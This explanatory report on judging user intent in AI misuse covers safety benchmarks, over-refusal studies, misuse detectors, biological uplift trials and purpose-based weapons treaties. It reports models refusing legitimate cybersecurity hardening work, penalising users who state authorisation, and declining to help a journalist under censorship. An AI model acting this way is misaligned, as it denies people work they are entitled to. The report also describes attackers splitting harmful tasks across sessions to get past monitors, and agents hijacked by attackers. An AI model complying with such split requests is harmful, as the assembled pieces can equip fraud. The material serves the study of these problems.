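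### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, collecting four responses to each prompt from each model. They compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completion. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, training data and general ability. Another AI model graded the responses and sorted the prompts by apparent intent, using only the text of each prompt to judge intent.

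| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: effect of safe completion | Production pair: GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer and slightly more helpful | 9 percentage points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, much more helpful | 10 percentage points safer, more helpful |

The helpfulness grades cover only responses that the grader judged safe. In the controlled pair, grades on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and safe alternatives instead of just refusing. However, on malicious prompts about illegal activity, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

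Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated about 90 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe and 85 percent of o3's. For the controlled pair, the figures were 90 percent with safe completion and 87 percent with refusal training.

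OpenAI was testing its own method, but the controlled comparison is fairly good evidence that the method helps when intent is unclear. The production gains are larger but harder to interpret, because GPT-5 is also a better model in many other ways. Reviewers still judged about one in ten of its responses unsafe. OpenAI (2025) has kept both tools in its Model Spec, the published rules for its models, where "refusal or safe completion" are the exceptions to following a user's instructions.

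### The same task with different intentions

Prompts from real users differ in more than intent. A malicious prompt may also be more technical than a benign one, for example, so a model that treats them differently may be reacting to the technical language. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (July 2026) deal with this in their benchmark, *OpenSafeIntent*, by holding the task fixed. Each of its 115 sets contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version, for 805 prompts in all. They tested twenty models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

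Small changes of wording still mattered a great deal, and not only for o3, the model in the fireworks example. On average across the models, all five wordings of the dual-use request got safe responses in 53.24 percent of sets, all five got unsafe responses in 21.39 percent, and the responses were mixed in the other 25.37 percent. A user willing to try five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe response in nearly half the sets.

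When models responded to a dual-use request with high-level information on the same topic, 58 percent of the responses were unsafe, compared with 52 percent when they answered the request directly. An answer without any instructions can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. When models recast the request as a safer task and answered that concretely, only 19 percent of responses were unsafe. For instance, a model asked how shoplifters defeat security tags might instead help a shopkeeper decide where to put the tags.

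This comparison raises a concern about safe completion, which relies on general guidance for the riskiest questions. It doesn't prove that recasting a request makes the response safer, because models may give general answers mostly to those questions. In the invented example, the general answer earned the highest reward because it scored 1 for safety. If it deserved only 0.3, its reward would be 0.18, the same as the detailed answer's. The method therefore depends heavily on how well the scoring model recognises risk in vague answers.

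Uppaal and colleagues also checked whether the models had failed to notice the danger. They showed each model the dual-use prompts to which it had given an unsafe response and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests that they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though they had responded unsafely the first time. Better judgement about requests would not fix cases where a model can identify the appropriate response but doesn't give it.

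The exact percentages may not be reliable, because AI models wrote the prompts, each test was a single exchange, and another model graded the responses. Ambiguous requests are also hard to grade. In a check on 120 prompts, the grading model's harm ratings for dual-use prompts differed from those of human annotators by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with about 0.2 points for benign and malicious prompts.

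The benchmark also can't test whether models detect a concealed purpose, because its prompts have only the intent their wording suggests. A model scores well if it helps fully with the benign version of a task and less with the malicious version. This behaviour is sensible, but a malicious user who expects it will send the benign version.

### Judging cybersecurity requests by their content

This problem is acute in cybersecurity because defenders study and imitate attacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their introductory text, but three leading models refused one and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that a user's true intent "cannot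 be reliably deduced in general" from a request.

They propose to ignore the stated purpose and rate five properties of the request itself:

- how much of an attack the response would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much technical expertise the response would supply
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

Scanning some code for weaknesses, for example, contributes little to an attack. Writing a program that exploits those weaknesses contributes more, and finding vulnerable targets and running the program against them contributes nearly everything. Each organisation would then set its own rule. A strict rule might allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit to defenders.

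The ratings can separate requests that look alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a type of network device. Standard catalogues of attack methods classify the two identically. But Windows administrators often set software to start automatically, and antivirus software would probably catch anyone abusing the method. Doing the same on the network device is rarer, takes more skill and is harder to detect, so the framework treats the second request as riskier.

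This scheme still uses some information about purpose, because how often legitimate users ask for something is a clue to why a person might be asking. But that frequency is a fact about users in general, so one user can't change it by adding a cover story.

The framework has two main weaknesses, both of which Linder and colleagues acknowledge. Its ratings come from experts, who sometimes disagree. It also evaluates each request in isolation, so it can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, as attackers did in the GTG-1002 campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

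A rule based on a request's content gives the same response to an attacker and to a professional hired to test a client's defences. Answering helps the attacker and refusing hinders the professional, so companies such as OpenAI now also run programmes that give verified defenders fuller answers.

### Refusals of legitimate requests

Suspicion of users is harmful when most of them are honest. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) concedes that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing the code or someone attacking it, and that restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith.

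*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts, counting vague advice as a refusal. They refused 30.5 percent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the rest. They also refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer before an attacker finds them.

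The models refused 21.8 percent of prompts in which students said they had permission, with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6 percent of the others. The prompts with such statements might have concerned riskier tasks, so Campbell and colleagues reworded them to remove the statement. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent.

Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failure to take authorisation into account, which is only partly fair. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the claim is weak evidence, and if it reliably unlocked help, attackers would soon add it to their prompts. It is therefore reasonable for a model to give the claim little weight. Counting it against the user is much harder to justify, because this penalises honest people for explaining themselves. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

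Models also refuse when the user's purpose is clear and, on most views, good. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked eighteen configurations of recent models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The models declined 75.4 percent of the time, and in more than half of all cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined. The models had the relevant information about purpose and didn't act on it. People will also disagree about some of these cases, which raises Hagendorff's point that someone has to decide whose idea of a bad purpose to use.

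Developers can reduce both kinds of error by building better models, but at any given level of ability, reducing one kind tends to increase the other. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should give it. It should decline some other tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm people. If the possible harm is small enough, Claude can help with a task even when most users want it for bad reasons.

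This approach estimates the purposes of a group of users instead of judging one person's. A supplier that tries to identify the bad users in the group faces the base-rate problem, in which most of the users flagged by even an accurate detector are innocent because bad users are rare.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If 100 of a million requests are malicious, it flags 10,089 requests, but only 90 of those are malicious.

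The same detector looks much better when malicious requests are more common:

| Malicious requests per million | Requests flagged | Malicious requests among them | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18,900 | 9,000 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives a general way to see how good a detector has to be. Let π be the share of cases that are truly bad, s the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and q the share of innocent cases that it flags. At least half the flags are correct only if

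s / q ≥ (1 − π) / π.

In the example with 100 malicious requests, the right-hand side is 9,999, while the detector's ratio is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 90 percent of malicious requests, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 11,000. For comparison, the paper estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

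Measurements on a related task show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests software meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case about 88 percent of the time. But when 2 percent of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch about 80 percent of them, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

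Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Closing 10,089 accounts to stop 90 malicious requests would be hard to defend, but giving 10,089 people a more general answer might be reasonable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point about phone fraud, where more false alarms are acceptable if a flag leads to calling a customer back before a large transfer than if it blocks routine calls.

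That paper also recommends screening only high-stakes decisions, so that attacks make up a larger share of what the detector checks. Suppose a supplier first picks out the 20,000 requests on dangerous topics, and these include all 100 malicious ones. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 90 malicious requests and 199 innocent ones, so 31 percent of its flags would be correct.

The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the innocent people who ask about dangerous topics include virologists and security testers, whose questions resemble an attacker's far more than a request for a recipe does. In the study of hijacked agents, 11.7 percent of flags were correct when the harmless cases were all ordinary, but only 3.9 percent were correct when they were all hard to tell from attacks.

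### What conversations and accounts reveal

This analysis assumes that the supplier sees only one request. Usually it can also see the rest of the conversation, earlier conversations from the same account and sometimes payment details. The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the supplier could reach 9,999 by combining the detector's ratio of 90 with a second, unrelated sign about 111 times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. That is a demanding standard, but several weaker signs together might meet it.

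A user's chat history can also be harder to fake than a single claim. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* considers a user who claims to be a nurse to get sensitive medical information. The essay advises against trusting the claim in a first message, because people learn which claims work and tell others. It recommends giving more weight to a long chat history that fits a nurse's work, since few people would go to the trouble of building one. It also recommends rules that still work when users largely know the rules.

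A longer record can also reveal that someone has split a harmful job into small tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes simulated conversations in which an assistant completes several of these tasks before it becomes clear that the user is combining them for something like fraud or harassment. Even if the assistant then refuses to continue, the user already has the earlier pieces.

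A user may also spread the pieces of a harmful project across separate conversations. In an example from *Magnet* (2026), a user asks for a login form in one session and for code that sends emails in another. Together they could make a phishing scam, which tricks people into entering their passwords on a fake page, but a detector that checks each session separately would flag neither. Magnet instead keeps a record of the capabilities each user has acquired across sessions and can compare that record with what a scam requires.

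The inventory shows what a user could now do, not what they intend to do. Many honest web developers need both a login form and code that sends emails, so their records would match the scammer's. Like Linder and colleagues' framework, Magnet mostly avoids the problem of reading intent rather than solving it.

Context helps more when a system has a narrow job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing each request with the purpose for which a company deployed its agent. Text that resembles an attack is normal for an agent that analyses security threats, but in requests to an agent that books flights, it can reveal that someone is using the agent for something else. A general assistant has no such purpose to compare requests with, because nearly any request is within its scope.

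When account monitoring finds something alarming, someone has to decide what it means. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the province sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Other lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). If the allegations are true, the monitoring worked and the failure came afterwards. But a company that reported every alarming conversation would also report many people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and the police would have the same trouble telling them apart from people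 planning violence.

A determined user can also limit the history a supplier sees by opening new accounts, dividing the work among several companies' models, or running a downloaded model that no supplier monitors. These precautions are much less trouble for someone who needs only one or two dangerous answers than for a fraud ring, which may need a model's help every day and so gives a supplier many chances to notice a pattern.

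## From possible misuse to actual harm

If suppliers can't reliably identify malicious users, the amount of harm depends on how many there are and how often they succeed. The argument's last premise is that, among many users, some will want to do harm and will succeed.

### The arithmetic of many users

Suppose that each of n users has the same small probability p of causing a particular harm, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them causes it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one case is

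1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Users | p is one in a million | p is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 million | practically certain | 63% |

With 100 million users, keeping the chance of even one case below 1 percent would require a p of about one in ten billion.

It helps to split p into three parts:

p = w × a × e,

where w is the chance that a user wants to cause the harm and tries to, a is the chance that someone who tries is able to, and e is the chance that nobody stops them. With invented values of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50 and 1 in 2, p comes to one in a million. A better tool mainly raises a, and a more popular one raises n. The relevant ability is that of people who want to do harm, which may be quite different from the average user's. Few people who want to start an epidemic are competent virologists, and this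 has probably protected everyone else a good deal.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because users share the same models, the same safeguards and the same laws of biology. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some method of attack works at all. If it works, each user's p is one in 100,000, and if it doesn't, p is zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attack by a million users falls from 63 percent to 10 percent. If the method does work, the expected number of attacks is ten. For a given average p, this shared uncertainty makes a first attack less likely, but attacks that do occur tend to come in clusters. Imitation can add to the clusters, since one successful attack shows other people what is possible.

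### People who would do harm at any cost

In the best-known argument of this kind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion using only glass, metal and a battery (*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019). One person with such a bomb could destroy a city but not civilization. But Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, out of hatred or delusion, for revenge or extortion, or just to see what would happen.

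Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world greatly strengthens preventive policing or global governance. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that if any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting such destruction, the existence of these people almost follows from the law of large numbers.

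The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom considers a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where that was possible. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that would kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

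Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His thought experiment gives good reason to think that some people would be willing to use an easily made bomb. But he assumes that they could make one, so the thought experiment doesn't show how close any real technology is to making that possible.

The number of willing people can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people and argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of its members. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is thin evidence for that cause, but his general point seems right. Halving the number of willing people would help most where the danger is already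 fairly small. If p is one in a million, it would cut the chance of at least one case from 63 to 39 percent for a million users, but for ten million users the chance would stay above 99 percent.

### Trials of biological uplift

Researchers have tried to measure how much AI improves people's ability in biology. They call this effect uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with a tool than with what was already available, usually an internet search.

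*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group any techniques. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that biologists commonly use to carry genes into cells.

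Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6 percent). AI may have helped people grow cells. In that task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

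This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. On the other hand, the organisers had already done some of the hardest work for the participants by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the project into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. Participants with AI also had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

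Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5 percent, while those with AI reached just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline finding, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

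Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score for comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. But the advantage disappeared on a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the participants no longer had to find the paper themselves. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finding and interpreting information, which is only part of making a pathogen.

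Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), before either trial appeared, that earlier assessments understated the danger by putting too much weight on the barrier of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also found that three models from 2024 could give accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA that anyone could buy.

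The laboratory trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The rest of the work was harder than the organisers expected, and accurate instructions are not enough for most beginners. Brent and McKelvey's stronger point is that assessments overlook people who already have some skill. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. They add that organised groups can pool their skills, and that a laboratory insider can get round many checks that would stop an outsider.

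### Newer results on weapons planning

In a larger study from July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or an unreleased model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Uplift met this standard only for radiological weapons. Amazon, whose researchers led the study, then changed the model, and in a repeat test the uplift for radiological weapons no longer met the standard.

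Biology showed the least uplift of the four. But a small improvement could fall short of such a demanding standard, and nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts' average estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties were as low as 2.6 percent. Even that figure would be alarming if accurate, because a hundred independent attempts would then have about a 93 percent chance of at least one success. But it is probably too high, because in a survey linked to the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

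No published laboratory trial of comparable size has tested the much stronger models of late 2026. The AI company Reflection compared an early version of its Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3, but only in a small written planning exercise that produced no statistically significant results (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company has only recently begun laboratory trials.

Automation could also reduce the practical skill a novice needs. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology and software, leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts. One model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Joining pieces of DNA is far short of producing a working virus, but it is one of the steps that most participants in the 2025 trial failed to complete.

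### Routine misuse in cybercrime and fraud

People already misuse AI for cybercrime. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI models through the steps of a break-in. Its makers designed it for red teaming, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

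The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. But attacks became faster, cheaper and more thorough. In 2025, the agency had expected AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions mostly by improving existing techniques. Misuse can therefore grow a lot without anyone gaining a new capability, because someone who wouldn't spend an evening on an attack may still run one that takes a computer a few minutes.

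AI can also let less skilled people do more. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising Anthropic's data on misuse of its models, describes attackers who would once have been considered unsophisticated but now work at the technical level of far more capable ones. The data covers only Anthropic's own models, which skilled attackers may avoid because Anthropic can see the misuse. They have reasonable alternatives in freely downloadable models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an evaluation in which one such model, Kimi 2.5, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with leading commercial models released about two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

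The timing of the rise in attacks suggests some caution about treating a quiet period as evidence of safety. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, and officials said much the same in early November. Yet the NCSC later dated the rise from September. People may have been misusing the tools for weeks before the overall numbers showed it.

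Fraud has the same features that make cybercrime common. Many more people want money than want to commit mass murder, and fraudsters lose little when an attempt fails. A fraudster whose message fools one person in ten thousand can send a million messages and expect a hundred victims. Someone trying to make a pathogen can't make nearly as many attempts, because each one takes time, money and materials and risks attracting attention.

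### Whether defenders keep up

Defenders have the same general-purpose tools as attackers, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that more misuse will mean proportionately more harm. Cybersecurity defenders are using them heavily. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month. The frameworks attackers use are also "noisy", meaning easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

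However, a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and many are slow to do so. An attacker needs to find only one weakness and can tolerate an AI agent's mistakes along the way, while a defender who lets an agent change a hospital's network risks breaking it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

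Attackers' tools are also still improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, even though the test's designers had planted no flaw in it. The same ability could help defenders find flaws first, so its effect will depend on how quickly they fix those flaws.

Defending against a pathogen takes longer than defending against a software attack. A company can sometimes send out a software fix within hours, but a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution while the disease spreads. AI may speed up vaccine design without doing much for those later stages. Measures that improve resilience, such as cleaning indoor air, would help whatever the attacker's intentions were.

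### Common and catastrophic harms

Many people want to commit common harms such as scams and break-ins, current tools make these easier, and such misuse is already documented. It is still unclear how much damage gets past the defences, but a society can learn from its failures because no single one is ruinous.

Nobody has shown that the premise holds for catastrophic harms. Sceptics can fairly point out that very few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, and that most of those who do lack the skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that information alone is not enough, since someone must also physically make and release something before any harm occurs. The paper's conclusion that AI added no meaningful risk beyond the internet was based on 2024 models, but those physical steps are still necessary.

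But the tolerable level of risk is much lower for a deadly epidemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people a year try to cause one and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is then about 1 percent in any year, or about 40 percent over fifty years if nothing changes. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the fifty-year chance would be about 51 percent. At 2.62 times, the top of the trial's range, it would be about 73 percent.

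The trial's estimate may not hold for a whole attack, because it describes single laboratory tasks and models from 2025. The starting figures matter even more. If only one person a year tried, the fifty-year chance would be about half a percent without AI and little more than 1 percent at the top of the range. Most disagreement about catastrophic misuse is about numbers like these, which nobody has measured well.

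## Treaties and product rules that turn on purpose

Governments have had to regulate dangerous technologies without good estimates of how many people would misuse them, and several important laws use purpose as the test. The biological and chemical weapons treaties ban countries from holding agents for hostile purposes. Export controls often depend on what a buyer will do with a product, and the European Union's AI Act classifies many AI systems by the uses their suppliers state. Some of these laws work fairly well, mostly where officials can observe a proxy for purpose, although the argument about intent implies that purposes are too hard to judge for such laws to work well.

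### The general-purpose criterion

The first article of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans any biological agent or toxin "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful ends. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, because it depends on the general purpose for which someone holds an agent rather than on a list of forbidden germs. The term is unrelated to general-purpose technology. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

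The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same device in its second article. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
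- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

Definitions based on purpose can cover agents that nobody has invented yet. In *The INTENT Framework*, a 2025 paper on the biological weapons treaty, Bijl, Cürük and Ding call the treaty's definition "future-proof" and argue that it already applies to pathogens made with gene editing or designed by AI, neither of which the drafters knew about. By contrast, the American law that defined smallpox by its gene sequence arguably covered the smallpox vaccine.

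The chemical treaty does have lists, called schedules, but they mainly guide inspections and don't define what a weapon is. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. Novichok agents were not yet on the schedules, but using one as a poison still violated the treaty. Member states added them the following year. Chlorine, the first poison gas that armies used on a large scale, is still not on the schedules because water companies and manufacturers need so much of it. The general-purpose criterion allows them to buy it by the tonne but still bans chlorine bombs.

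The clause on types and quantities ties purpose to what an outsider can see. Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith gave an example in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Some American officials had suggested that the treaty restricted tear gas only by forbidding its use in war. On that reading, a country could stockpile tear-gas shells for howitzers, provided it never used them in war.

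Chayes and colleagues answered by comparing the warehouse with each permitted purpose. Howitzer shells have no use in industry or medicine, and police don't use artillery for riot control. An army might want a few shells to train its troops to work in contaminated areas, but it would not need a stockpile for that. The only military purpose left is attacking people with the gas. The type and number of shells therefore make them a stockpile of chemical weapons, whatever the government says it intends.

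This reasoning works less well when the permitted purposes are vague. Chayes and colleagues noted that the treaty doesn't say whose law a country may enforce with toxic chemicals, or where. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement. Chayes and colleagues had proposed that, apart from executions, law enforcement should be limited to chemicals whose effects wear off quickly, a test the Moscow gas would probably have failed. Member states only voted to rule out such gases for law enforcement in 2021.

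The harder problem is that two people can have the same thing for different reasons. MegaSyn's list of 40,000 predicted poisons almost certainly broke no treaty, because its makers produced it as a warning. A government that generated the same list to choose a new nerve agent would be developing a chemical weapon, but no one could tell that from the file.

### Inspections for chemicals, none for biology

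The chemical treaty deals with this problem by making governments declare what they have and letting inspectors check. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants that handle more than set amounts of the scheduled chemicals. They only need to compare the equipment and the tonnes of chemical on site with what the government declared, and don't have to judge anyone's motives.

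In *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Alexander Kelle describes the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four countries declared stockpiles at 33 locations, where previously only the United States and Russia had officially admitted to having any. Eleven countries declared 61 current or former chemical weapons factories. Destruction took much longer than planned, but the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023.

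The treaty's written assurances about purpose seem to have worked less well. A member that sells certain chemicals to a country outside the treaty must obtain an end-use certificate stating what the chemicals are for. Kelle reports that members argued for a long time about what kind of certificate to require and who should issue it. Even after they agreed, some doubted that others were complying.

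Inspectors can also check only what a government declares or somebody else finds. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had attacked towns with sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Sarin was on the treaty's schedules, but Syria had hidden some of its programme. The chlorine was a common industrial product that inspectors didn't routinely count.

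The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that was supposed to make civilian medicines. Governments began serious work on verification in the early 1990s and drafted a binding agreement, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets.

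Members set up a new working group in 2022, but it has not yet agreed on anything. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Biology would be harder to inspect even with the political will, because "quantities" mean less when the material can reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have about 280 trillion descendants after a day:

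2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

Food supply limits how far a culture can grow, but a laboratory can still turn a small frozen sample into a large quantity within days. An inspector who finds a single vial therefore learns little about how much its owner could have next week. A nerve agent doesn't multiply, so a country that wants ten tonnes has to manufacture the full amount.

Countries also disagree about what the biological treaty covers. Bijl and colleagues describe how Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of using a plane to spread a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*. In the discussions that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the treaty didn't apply to insects. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had found evidence of American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, and other countries dismissed this as disinformation. The treaty has no inspections, which protects countries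 that cheat and leaves a falsely accused country with no convincing way to clear itself.

### Four indicators in place of proof

Bijl and colleagues think the definition should stay as it is, and that what the treaty lacks is a practical way to apply it. They regard a strict finding of intent as "practically impossible to prove". Their INTENT framework replaces it with four indicators that auditors could observe at a laboratory or factory:

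| Indicator | Examples of warning signs |
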